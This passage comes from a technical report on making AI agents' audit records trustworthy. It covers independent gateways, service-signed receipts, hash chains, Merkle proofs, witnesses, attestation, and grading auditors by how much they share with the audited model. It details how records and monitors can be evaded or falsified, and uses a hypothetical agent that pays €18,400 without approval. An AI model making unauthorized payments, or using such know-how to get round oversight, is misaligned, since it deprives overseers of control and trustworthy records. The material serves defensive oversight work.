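Those receipts help an operator check its own model, but they do little for a customer who wants to check the operator. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that the receipts offer no defence against a compromised operator, because the operator controls the runtime. Basu's scheme also uses the same secret key to sign and verify receipts, so anyone who can verify a receipt can forge one.

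A sidecar can catch actions that the runtime missed. Some work from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which is outside the agent's own process and so would be harder for a hijacked agent to interfere with. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) observes new processes, file operations and network activity from there. *AgentSight* (2025) also intercepts encrypted traffic to connect what the agent asked for with what the machine did. If a script started by the agent opens its own connection to the bank, such an observer could record it. But the operator normally controls the kernel too. Figuera reports that the company behind Pipelock, a commercial sidecar, shipped a version that the operator runs and had only planned signing by an independent third party.

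The main advantage of a gateway is that someone other than the operator can run it. The furniture maker could place its own gateway between the platform and the bank. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format that would suit this arrangement. Each signed receipt contains the identity of whoever made the decision, the tool, the policy result and the time, and an auditor can verify it without contacting its issuer. A receipt would prove that the gateway had permitted the payment, but not that the bank had made it.

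A gateway's log is complete only if the agent cannot reach the outside network any other way. Dai and colleagues confined each of the 84 runs to a network whose only exit was their logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. A customer cannot seal off a hosted platform's network, but it could get much the same effect for payments by keeping the bank credential in its own gateway, so that requests sent by any other route would fail.

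Some recorders, like Jing's auditor, are independent of the agent but not of the operator. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes that the governance platform running the log sign each entry with its own key. This stops an agent from forging its own trail but does not stop the platform from forging it.

None of these recorders covers the whole timber payment. The runtime records which invoice the agent read, an authorization server can hold the manager's approval, and the bank records whether the money moved. A 2026 draft architecture for agent auditing, posted with the IETF, the internet's standards body, therefore spreads record-keeping across the system and links intent, delegation, authorization and execution. Zhao and colleagues want guidance to require a named second writer for each type of consequential action and routine comparison of the two records. Those records would need a shared identifier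 for each action, because without one an auditor may have no reliable way to match their entries, even if both logs are accurate.

### Writing the record before the action

The timing of an entry also matters, because one written after a payment can show that the money went out but not that anything checked the payment beforehand. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format with rules about who records entries and when. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, meaning one person's proposal to the IETF and not an adopted standard, and it expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

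In Sharif's draft, who should write the records depends on which of five trust levels applies. At the two lowest, where no outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity, the agent may write its own records and should disclose this in the first entry. At the three higher levels, a gateway, sidecar or outside monitor "should" write the records and sign them with its own key. In standards language, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, so the draft does not ban self-recording at any level.

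The levels are an odd basis for this rule because they measure how well others can verify an agent's identity, not how much damage it can do. The rule therefore lets the agents whose identities are least certain keep their own records. Sharif also reasons that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is plausible when an outsider runs the gateway, but when the operator runs it, all of the operator's incentives still apply.

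The draft's timing rules are stronger. Every record must state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. If the system refuses an action or refers it to a person, it must record that decision first. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires a record before any action that changes something outside the system, moves money or delegates work to another agent. A second record then gives the outcome and should refer back to the first.

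For the timber payment, the recorder would save the authorization, release the request, and then save the bank's response. If the platform crashed before the response was saved, an auditor could tell from the unmatched first record that the payment might have gone through. If the recorder wrote only a single record at the end, the same crash could leave no trace.

The recorder works best if it can block the action. A gateway can refuse to forward a payment until it has saved the record, while a sidecar that only watches may record the payment too late. The recorder also labels its own entries as written before or after the action. Falsely labelling a late entry as an early one breaks Sharif's rules, but the hash chain would not reveal it, because the chain fixes the order of entries but not when the actions happened. A timestamp from an outside authority would help, but the draft recommends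 one only at the two highest trust levels.

To protect privacy, the draft forbids storing raw inputs and outputs and records a tool's parameters as a digest. An auditor could not read the payee of a payment from the digest, but could use it to check a copy of the payment instruction that someone else had kept. If only the operator had kept a copy, the auditor would still depend on the operator.

Speed is a weaker objection. Nian and colleagues describe a system that intercepts each tool call, applies the policy and produces a signed record as part of the same process. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls, and no more than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Sharif's outside timestamps would take longer, at an estimated 50 to 200 milliseconds each, although a recorder can batch them.

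### Receipts signed by the called service

The bank, which neither the agent nor the operator controls, records the timber payment. Figuera's *Notarized Agents* extends this idea to every service an agent calls. In Figuera's survey of similar schemes, the signer is usually the agent, its platform, a sidecar, or a gateway or proxy under the operator's control. In Sello, Figuera's own protocol, the called service signs instead. Sello assumes an adversary who controls the agent, the runtime, the operator's network and all of the operator's logs. The adversary does not have the services' signing keys or the private key of the agent's owner (here, the furniture maker).

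For the timber payment, Sello would work as follows:

1. The agent calls the bank and presents an authorization token, a signed pass that also contains the furniture maker's public encryption key. The bank verifies the issuer's signature, so the agent cannot swap in a different key.
2. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
3. The bank prepares a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and digests of the request and response.
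4. The bank encrypts the receipt with the furniture maker's public key, so that only the furniture maker can read it.
5. The bank signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. The bank publishes it to a transparency log, a public append-only log that outside witnesses countersign. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.

To reconstruct what the agent did, the furniture maker computes a digest of the token and searches the log for receipts that contain it. For each receipt, the furniture maker verifies the log's proof, checks the signature using the bank's public key from a registry, and then decrypts the receipt. The operator cannot forge a receipt without the bank's signing key or read one without the furniture maker's private key.

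Receipts need little computing time or storage. On a laptop, Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, and each receipt took up less than half a kilobyte. The tests used a mock log on the same machine, so they exclude the time needed to reach a public one. Figuera suggests publishing in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait. However, the service acts before it issues a receipt, so a crash between the two steps could leave a completed payment with no receipt.

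The protocol also needs a trustworthy token issuer. The furniture maker searches by token, so it finds receipts only for tokens it knows. If the operator could issue tokens that the bank accepts, it could pay with one the furniture maker had never seen. The furniture maker or an independent identity service should therefore issue the tokens.

### Actions that leave no receipt

Sello covers only calls to participating services. An agent that deletes files on the platform's own machine, or copies customer data to another program there, produces no receipt. Figuera considers this the protocol's most fundamental limitation, because an owner who sees an empty log cannot tell whether the agent was idle or acting elsewhere. The same-records lemma applies because both histories leave the same records.

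Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which certain services would send the owner regular signals during a session, whether or not the agent called those services. A missing signal would suggest interference. But the operator could still block the signals, and an agent could delete a local file without interrupting them.

A service can also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. The defence is to compare receipts from several services. A genuine purchase might leave receipts from both the seller and the bank, so a receipt from only one would look suspicious. This comparison won't always catch a false receipt, and it fails if every service involved is dishonest. If the platform's owner also owns the called service, the owner can produce a false receipt without colluding with anyone.

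A log could withhold accurate receipts from the owner. If twenty receipts match a search, the log could return only ten, and each of the ten would pass every check. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log, or use several logs and search them all. Figuera also suggests that logs could sign a statement that their search results are complete, but the first version of Sello doesn't include this.

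The hardest problem is persuading services to take part. Figuera reports that adoption was zero in May 2026 and that services had no reason to issue receipts. Sello's software page now offers a Python kit for services, but issuing a receipt already takes little computing time, so better software alone is unlikely to persuade them. A service might even prefer not to sign receipts, because a customer could use them against it in a dispute. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could make settlement depend on them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them.

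Until then, customers can use the records that services already keep. A bank statement lists every payment from an account, whichever program requested it, and needs no new protocol. The furniture maker could give the agent a bank account that no other person or program uses. If a payment then appeared on the statement but not in the operator's log, the furniture maker could trace it to the agent's credentials much more easily than it could trace the fourth email.

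## Keeping the operator from rewriting stored records

The evidence of who approved the €18,400 payment usually sits in the operator's audit store, where someone could change it months later when a dispute begins. Protections against this range from separate administrator accounts to special hardware. Several of the cheaper ones work well against a hijacked agent or a dishonest engineer but do little against the company that runs the store. All of them protect only existing records, so they can't help if the approval was never recorded.

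### Separate accounts and write-once storage

The simplest protection is to keep the records in an account that the people running the agents cannot change. AWS's *Security OU*, part of its security reference design, uses one account to manage an organisation's log trail and another to store the log files. The organisation's other accounts can view the trail but not alter it. AWS reserves the storage account for security logs and backups, and wants access limited to controlled, automated and monitored mechanisms.

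Like NIST's AU-9 controls, this stops an intruder in the agent's account or the engineer who maintains the agent from rewriting stored records, but it doesn't stop the managers of the organisation that owns all the accounts.

Write-once storage keeps a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock, and the web console requests the override automatically when one of them deletes a file. In compliance mode, not even the root user, the account's most powerful login, can delete or overwrite a locked file. Users can extend the lock but not shorten it. For agents' audit trails, AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends compliance mode and suggests keeping compliance logs for one to seven years.

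Compliance mode restrains the operator's managers as well as its engineers, because another company enforces the lock. But each lock protects one version of a file, so the operator can still upload an altered version under the same name, or add a marker that makes the file look deleted. The original survives, but an auditor who asks only for the current version will miss it. The operator can also remove locked files early by deleting the whole account. Deleting the account would be hard to hide, though losing an account that holds only logs would do the business little harm.

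The lock starts only when a file arrives, so the operator can still edit records that are waiting for upload. AWS also has its own agent platform, and for agents on that platform, AWS would both run the agents and enforce the lock.

### Why an operator can rebuild a hash chain

A hash chain makes changes visible instead of preventing them. Sharif's proposed log format gives the exact rule:

`prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))`

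JCS writes the previous record in a standard form, so the same content always produces the same bytes. SHA-256 turns those bytes into a 32-byte digest, and "hex" writes the digest as 64 characters, which record N stores. The first record in a session has no predecessor, so its field is empty.

Suppose the timber payment produced three records, and write H(R) for the digest of record R.

| Record | Content | Digest it carries |
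|---|---|---|
| R1 | The clerk tells the agent to pay the invoice | None |
| R2 | The agent sends €18,400 without an approval | H(R1) |
| R3 | The bank confirms the payment | H(R2) |

The operator later wants the log to show that the finance manager approved the payment. If it changes only R2, verification fails at R3, which still contains the digest of the original R2. But computing a SHA-256 digest requires no secret, so the operator can compute the digest of the altered R2 and write it into R3, and the chain then passes every check. If there were later records, the operator would update each of them in the same way.

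Saving H(R3) on the day of the payment would let the furniture maker detect the rewrite. The operator's new R3 contains a different digest than the original R3 did, so the new record's own digest doesn't match the saved value. Nobody knows a practical way to find another record with the same SHA-256 digest. The saved value is a checkpoint, and its 32 bytes expose a change to any of the three records. But a checkpoint protects only the records up to that point. If the furniture maker had saved only H(R1), the operator could have rewritten R2 and R3, and H(R1) would still match.

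When a session closes, Sharif's format produces a suitable value by computing a single digest from all the links in the chain. The draft advises implementers to store this digest in a separate append-only system, which helps the customer only if someone other than the operator runs that system.

Privacy law may require the operator to erase a record. In Sharif's format, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that preserves the original's digest, and validators accept the break in the chain. An auditor can see that something is missing, but the operator supplies the reason, so the auditor would need to see the erasure request behind each tombstone.

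### Signatures and whose key made them

Signatures are optional in Sharif's format. When a record is signed, the signer computes a digest of the record and signs it with a private key, and the next link in the chain also covers the signature. Someone who controls the store but lacks the signing key, such as a database administrator or hosting provider, could recalculate the digests after an edit but could not produce a valid signature for the altered record.

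The operator usually holds both the signing key and the stored records, so it can alter the records, rebuild the chain and sign it again. Signatures protect the customer against such changes only when someone else holds the key.

A customer could use Amazon's cloud logs as evidence in some disputes with an agent company that rents its machines from AWS. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest file lists the last hour's log files with their hashes and includes the previous digest file's signature. The agent company cannot forge AWS's signature. However, the logs record calls to AWS services, not what a finance manager saw on an approval screen. In a dispute with AWS itself, they have the same weakness as any other operator's signed log.

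### Proving that a record is in the log

To check one old payment against a checkpoint, the holder of a hash chain needs every record from the payment up to the checkpoint. That can be a lot of data, and some of it may concern other customers. With a Merkle tree, the check needs much less data. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify one in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and note that the mechanism would work for any binary data.

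The log computes a digest of each record, joins neighbouring digests in pairs, and computes a digest of each pair. It repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. With seven records, the tree looks like this:

```
              root
            /      \
          k          l
        /   \      /   \
       g     h    i     j
      / \   / \  / \    |
     a   b c   d e  f   |
     1   2 3   4 5  6   7
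```

The letters are digests and the numbers are records. Suppose the timber payment is record 4. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies the digests c, g and l, which form an inclusion proof. The furniture maker computes d from its own copy of the record, then combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the root. If the result matches the root in a checkpoint, the log contains exactly that record. An altered record would give a different d and therefore a different root.

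Each level of the tree adds one 32-byte digest to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records has 20 levels, so the proof is 640 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds another 32 bytes.

The operator needs a consistency proof to show that it kept the earlier records when it issued a newer checkpoint, because an inclusion proof relates a record to only one checkpoint. Suppose the furniture maker saved the root, the digest of g and c, when the log had three records. Once the log has seven records, the operator supplies c, d, g and l. The furniture maker combines g with c and compares the result with the old root. It then uses all four digests to compute the new root, as before. If both match, the first three records have not changed. If the operator had altered record 2, the g that fits the new tree would no longer reproduce the old root.

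According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof contains at most as many digests as the number of levels plus one. For the log of 1,048,576 records, the maximum is 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

### Different histories for different readers

Neither kind of proof catches an operator that keeps two logs. Both logs could begin with the clerk's instruction and go on to show the payment, but only one would show the manager's approval. If the operator shows one log to the furniture maker and the other to an auditor, each sees a log that grows properly and passes every check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log could do this, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy to other work.

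The two readers would discover the deception if they compared checkpoints, because the roots would differ. In practice, they may never be in contact. A witness makes the comparison for them. In *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, Mih (2026) specifies how this could work for a log that the operator runs on its own machines:

1. The operator sends the witness a signed checkpoint containing the log's size and a digest that commits to its whole history. The checkpoint also repeats the size and digest from the previous one.
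2. The witness compares those earlier values with the last checkpoint it accepted from this log.
3. The witness verifies a consistency proof between the two.
4. If everything matches, the witness signs the new checkpoint and keeps a copy.
5. If anything differs, the witness refuses to sign, and must treat the failure as evidence that the log has changed, never as an error to retry.

The records stay with the operator. The witness learns the size of the log and how often the operator issues checkpoints, but nothing about the payments. Mih's document is an individual proposal to the IETF from August 2026, not an adopted standard.

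An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting histories, but an operator with two witnesses could show a different history to each. According to a 2022 message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, a witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting history. Readers therefore need signatures from several independent witnesses.

They also need rules that make their witnesses overlap. Suppose the furniture maker and the auditor agree on a list of five witnesses and accept a checkpoint only if three have signed it. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so the operator cannot get both histories accepted unless at least one witness is dishonest. If they require four signatures, any two groups share at least three members, and the operator needs three dishonest witnesses. But with that stricter rule, two witnesses going offline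 together would block every new checkpoint.

Mih sets several conditions that a customer could copy into a contract. The operator must name its witnesses, and any witness it runs itself counts only as a replica. It must also declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a witness notices when one is missing. A service that only timestamps checkpoints proves that they existed on a certain date, but not that each one extends the last.

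Records written since the last witnessed checkpoint still have no outside protection. Mih says that a witnessed log proves "completeness", but only in the sense that nobody has removed an entry from the committed history. It cannot show that every action has an entry, or that the operator keeps no other log. The witness also has no copy of the records, so if the operator destroys its store, the witness can prove how many entries existed but cannot recover any of them.

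### What the protections cost

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) built a recorder that combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and replaces the witnesses with a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many separate computers maintain. They then measured what each layer added.

Each record has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. The recorder links the records in a hash chain and groups them into batches, usually of 100. For each batch t, it computes a Merkle root Mₜ and combines it with the value from the previous batch:

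`R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t-1))`

The double bar means that the recorder joins the two values before hashing them. The recorder publishes the 32-byte result on the blockchain with a pointer to the previous result, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The content of the records stays off the blockchain, and the operator can encrypt each record with a separate key. An auditor investigating three payments can then receive three keys and read only those records.

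Recording an event with the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain text logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% took about 30 milliseconds, because every hundredth event closes a batch and prepares a blockchain transaction. That figure excludes sending the transaction, which Bindschaedler and colleagues would do in the background. Most of the events were synthetic, but the researchers also replayed 38 events from five real coding-agent runs, and the added delay was even smaller.

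Publishing one value for every 100 events would cost about $6,885 in blockchain fees per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These figures combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of records uncommitted. Batches of ten cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95 per 100,000 events, so cost is a weak reason to leave records uncommitted for long.

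In the tampering tests, the researchers edited, deleted and reordered records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone caught every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last record, which has no later record to expose a change. Adding Merkle trees brought detection to 100%.

The chain caught these attackers because they left the later digests unchanged. An operator would recalculate them, as in the example with R1, R2 and R3. In the closest test to that, the researchers recorded a second, internally valid history. The chain and the Merkle trees detected it at none of the ten positions, while comparison with the published values detected it at all ten. This result matters most to a customer who doubts the operator, and it comes entirely from the outside commitment. A dishonest operator could also rebuild the chain quickly.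 At about 48 microseconds per record, a million records would take less than a minute.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a blockchain lets two parties verify a record without first agreeing on whom to trust. That is mostly right, but readers still have to learn which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and the operator publishes that information. They also did not test an alternative, and they concede that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who can agree on one. The furniture maker already has a contract with the operator, so it could name the witnesses there and do without the blockchain.

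Completeness is "an explicit non-goal" of the design, so it offers no guarantees about actions that bypass the recorder. The operator could also suppress a single event before closing a batch, and no one could detect this from the log alone.

### Proving which recorder ran

Attested execution lets an outsider check which program writes the records. The recorder runs in a protected part of the processor, which the machine's administrator cannot read or change. The processor computes a digest of the code it has loaded and signs the digest with a key that the administrator should be unable to extract. The outsider compares this digest with that of a published version of the recorder. If the operator has added a line that leaves unapproved payments out of the records, the digests will differ.

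Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this for the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls, but leave it as future work, so their measurements don't include its overhead. It would let an outsider check that the operator left the recorder on, so the customer wouldn't have to trust the operator about that. They expect it to make the recorder harder to bypass, but don't expect it to make the record complete. It would help most if the protected gateway also held the only bank credential.

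Someone also has to read the published code, because an attestation can show which recorder is running but not whether it is well written. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar point about certificates that verify a running process, which prove that a trusted process is on the network but don't guarantee what it will do next. This limit is severe for an agent, whose behaviour depends on a language model, but matters less for a recorder, which can be a short program that does the same thing every time.

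Attestation also doesn't replace checkpoints. The recorder usually stores its records on an ordinary disk outside the protected hardware, where the hosting provider could restore yesterday's copy. Attestation would still confirm that the recorder is genuine, even though the log would be missing a day of records.

### An architecture that keeps the roles apart

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal posted with the IETF in May 2026, assigns these protections to separate roles. Users, agents and outside services each write records of their own conduct and send them to an auditing service with three parts. Attestation ties each record to the software that was running when the record was written. The audit store keeps the records for authorised auditors. The transparency log registers them so nobody can later deny they existed.

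All three are separate from the agent, and different parties may run them if the auditor needs that. The proposal treats the audit store as only partly trusted and checks it against records from the called services and entries in the transparency log. If a customer fears that one transparency log might be untrustworthy, the proposal recommends registering records with several logs and comparing them.

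However, the roles are functions, and one party may hold several. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that letting the agent's host process also act as the recorder simplifies deployment but "introduces recorder-collusion threats". They offer two remedies, an independent recorder or registration in a transparency log, and seem to treat either as sufficient.

The remedies offer different protections. A transparency log preserves whatever the recorder submits, so if the host process invents an approval and registers it promptly, the log will issue a valid receipt for it. An independent recorder might at least detect that no approval arrived. The requirement that the auditing service be "logically distinct" is also weak, since a second program on the operator's own machine could satisfy it. The proposal explicitly leaves collusion across all the roles unsolved, and a company that runs the agent, the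 recorder, the store and the log could falsify records without colluding with anyone.

A newer version appeared on 7 September 2026, under the title *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. It keeps the warning and adds an option for each agent to run its own audit store and send its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this places more trust in whoever runs the agent. It could still help the furniture maker if the timber supplier's agent runs on another company's platform, because the supplier's store would hold a copy that the furniture maker's operator cannot rewrite. If both agents run on the same platform, the operator may control both copies.

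Neither version is a standard. Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, for a session aimed at forming a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined on 6 July 2026.

### What an operator can still do

Suppose the operator wants its records to show that the finance manager approved the timber payment. Each protection leaves it some way to try.

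| Protection in place | How a false approval could still get into the record |
|---|---|
| Separate accounts | A manager with authority over both accounts orders an edit |
| Write-once storage | The operator edits the record before upload, or uploads a second version |
| Hash chain | The operator rebuilds the chain from the edited record onwards |
| Signatures | The operator signs the rebuilt chain with its own key |
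| Merkle log with outside witnesses | The operator writes the false approval before the next checkpoint |
| Attested recorder | Other software sends the recorder a false approval, or someone breaks the hardware |

The table is ordered roughly from weak to strong, but a hash chain that the operator holds protects the customer less than write-once storage at another company does.

Fabrication before commitment is the hardest of these to remove. Suppose the operator issues a checkpoint every hour and the unapproved payment goes out at 10:05. An engineer who notices at 10:20 has until 11:00 to write an approval into the record. After that, every inclusion proof will confirm the false entry. In Mih's words, the result is "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". Checkpoints every ten seconds would stop this engineer, who needed time to notice the problem, but not software that invents an approval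 at the moment of payment. The furniture maker can expose that only with evidence from outside the operator's systems, such as the signed approval that Schrock proposes.

A compromise of the protected hardware has wider effects. Bindschaedler and colleagues name two ways it could happen: a stolen attestation key or a side channel (a leak of information through something like the processor's timing). With a stolen key, an ordinary computer could produce what looks like proof that it is running the published recorder. An auditor who learned of the theft would have to doubt every record since the earliest date the key could have been stolen. Outside checkpoints from before that date would still show that nobody had rewritten the older records.

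## Grading how independent an audit is

Even if nobody can rewrite the record of the timber payment, an auditor may miss a problem in it or choose not to report it. Professional codes focus on the auditor's interests and relationships, and treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander instead propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. An auditor can then score well on one scale and badly on another, which is likely when companies use AI agents to audit other agents. The proposal includes a mathematical model, but nobody has yet tested it on real audits of agents.

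### Three scales, of which the lowest counts

The P (principal) grade depends on who controls the auditor. The S (substrate) grade depends on how much the auditor and the agent rely on the same technical components, such as the model, its training data, tools, hosting and guardrails (filters that block unsafe inputs or outputs). The E (evidence) grade depends on who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

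| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what auditor and agent share | E: what the evidence survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | Nothing: it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | Editing by the agent: the provider keeps the logs |
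| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud: the model family, vendor and tools all differ | Later changes by the operator, host or provider: the records are signed and outsiders witness the log |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component and no route to the data, with technical origins that others can verify | Invention of records by the provider: attested execution produces them |

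An audit report lists all three grades, and the overall grade is the lowest of them. Suppose the operator's compliance department checks the timber payment using an agent that is built on the same model and tools and reads the operator's ordinary logs. The audit's grades are (1, 0, 1), so its overall grade is 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander justify the rule by imagining someone who wants a favourable opinion that the agent doesn't deserve. That person needs to defeat the audit in only one way. An auditor controlled by the company will approve anything, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and altered evidence will support any conclusion. An average would hide such a weakness. Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor, who then runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of itself. That audit would score (3, 0, 0), which averages to 1, but its overall grade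 would be 0.

If either side won't disclose its components, S cannot exceed 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". E is the grade of the weakest record the opinion depends on, so one excellent record can't make up for a poor one. A named person must sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it, although AI systems may gather the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest provisional minimum grades of (1, 1, 1) for low-risk uses, (2, 2, 2) for high-risk uses and (3, 2, 3) for safety-critical ones.

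The P scale works best when there is a single audited party, but agent platforms have at least two. The furniture maker's own audit team gets a 1 when it investigates the clerk, who works for the same company. The same team could get a 3 when it investigates the operator, which neither pays nor instructs it, if the contract gives the team enforceable access to the records. A P grade therefore means little unless the audit report also names the party being investigated.

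### A second auditor with the same blind spots

The S scale has the most mathematics behind it. Let p_A be the probability that the agent misses a fault, and p_B the probability that the auditor misses it. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, both miss the fault with probability p_A × p_B. If they tend to coincide, the probability is higher:

`Pr(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √( p_A (1 − p_A) p_B (1 − p_B) )`

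Here ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both miss rates are 0.10, the square root is 0.09, so the probability that both miss rises from 0.01 when ρ is 0 to 0.10 when ρ is 1. When ρ is 1, the auditor misses everything the agent missed.

To explain where the correlation comes from, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow the beta factor from safety engineering, where it means the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose each shared component c has a probability γ_c of making both parties miss a fault. The probability that at least one of the components does so is:

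`γ = 1 − ∏(1 − γ_c)`

If none of them does, each party may still miss the fault on its own, with probability q. When both have the same overall miss rate p, this gives:

`p = γ + (1 − γ) q`

`Pr(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ) q²`

Beta is γ/p, the share of misses that have a common cause. For an auditor that matches the agent's model, prompts and tools, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a miss rate of 0.10 and a beta of 0.90:

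1. Common causes make both parties miss γ = 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 of all faults.
2. The probability of a separate miss is q = (0.10 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 0.011.
3. Both parties miss 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or about 0.0901 of all faults.
4. The auditor is useful only for the 0.10 of faults that the agent missed. It misses 0.0901 / 0.10 = 90.1% of those and catches 9.9%.
5. If an internal team reports what it finds with probability 0.6, then 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% of the missed faults come to light.

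Out of 10,000 faults, the agent would miss 1,000, the auditor would catch 99 of those, and the team would report about 59. An equally skilled auditor whose misses were independent of the agent's would catch 900 of the 1,000.

More auditors of the same kind barely improve matters. With k of them, the probability that a fault escapes is γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. This can never fall below γ, or 9% of all faults in the example, whereas the agent and one unrelated auditor would together miss only 1%. A formula from survey sampling puts the same idea in terms of votes. If n auditors have a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth this many independent ones:

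`n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)`

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is worth more than two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander set beta at 0.70 for S grade 1, 0.46 for grade 2 and 0.05 for grade 3. The auditor then catches 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9% of the faults that the agent missed. Only the 0.46 comes from a measurement of AI systems. The 0.05 is the top of the range that IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, expects when engineers deliberately use different designs.

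### How often different models make the same mistakes

The 0.46 is based on a measurement in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine language models from seven families how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were related, each pair already labelled by a hundred people. All nine models got 51 of the pairs wrong. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would have been expected. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

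Ghanem and Al-Bander rounded the panel to two votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Using Kohli's own figure would raise the catch rate at grade 2 from 50.9% to about 55%, so the rounding makes little difference.

The gap between grades 1 and 2 is harder to defend. In Kohli's data, pairs of models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, hardly more than the 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. With these correlations and a miss rate of 0.10, the joint-miss formula gives a catch rate for missed faults of about 51% for an auditor from the agent's family and about 55% for one from another family. Changing vendor therefore adds four percentage points, compared with the 22 assumed in the S scale. The comparison is imperfect because the panel had only two same-family pairs, and grade 1 also covers shared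 tools and guardrails, which weren't part of the sentence test.

Studies disagree about how much a change of vendor helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate substantially more between models that share a developer or base architecture, which supports the S scale. It also found more correlation among more accurate models, so better auditors might be less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), however, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those correlations describe the size of errors in probability estimates, so they can't replace ρ in the formula, but they are a reason not to assume that models from different vendors are independent.

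The evidence is better for giving a 0 to an auditor that uses the agent's own model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on checking answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for how convincing each model's errors were in general.

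The closest test to an audit is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). It used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by one model, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight outside model did no better than the model that wrote the work.

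The S scale omits the auditor's capability. It covers only what the auditor shares with the agent, so a weak model from another vendor could get a 2 even if it misses most faults. The evidence for Song's comparison is also incomplete. Song had no raw output from the same-model reviews and excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.

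Both parties can also misread the same instructions. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote a program from the same specification, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

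If the furniture maker's policy is unclear about who may approve a timber payment, an auditor built on entirely different technology may misread it just as the agent did. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that no inventory of components would list such an error.

Shared mistakes make a second opinion less valuable, but not worthless. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts. But its most reliable pair of models succeeded 97% of the time, slightly less than the better of the two did alone.

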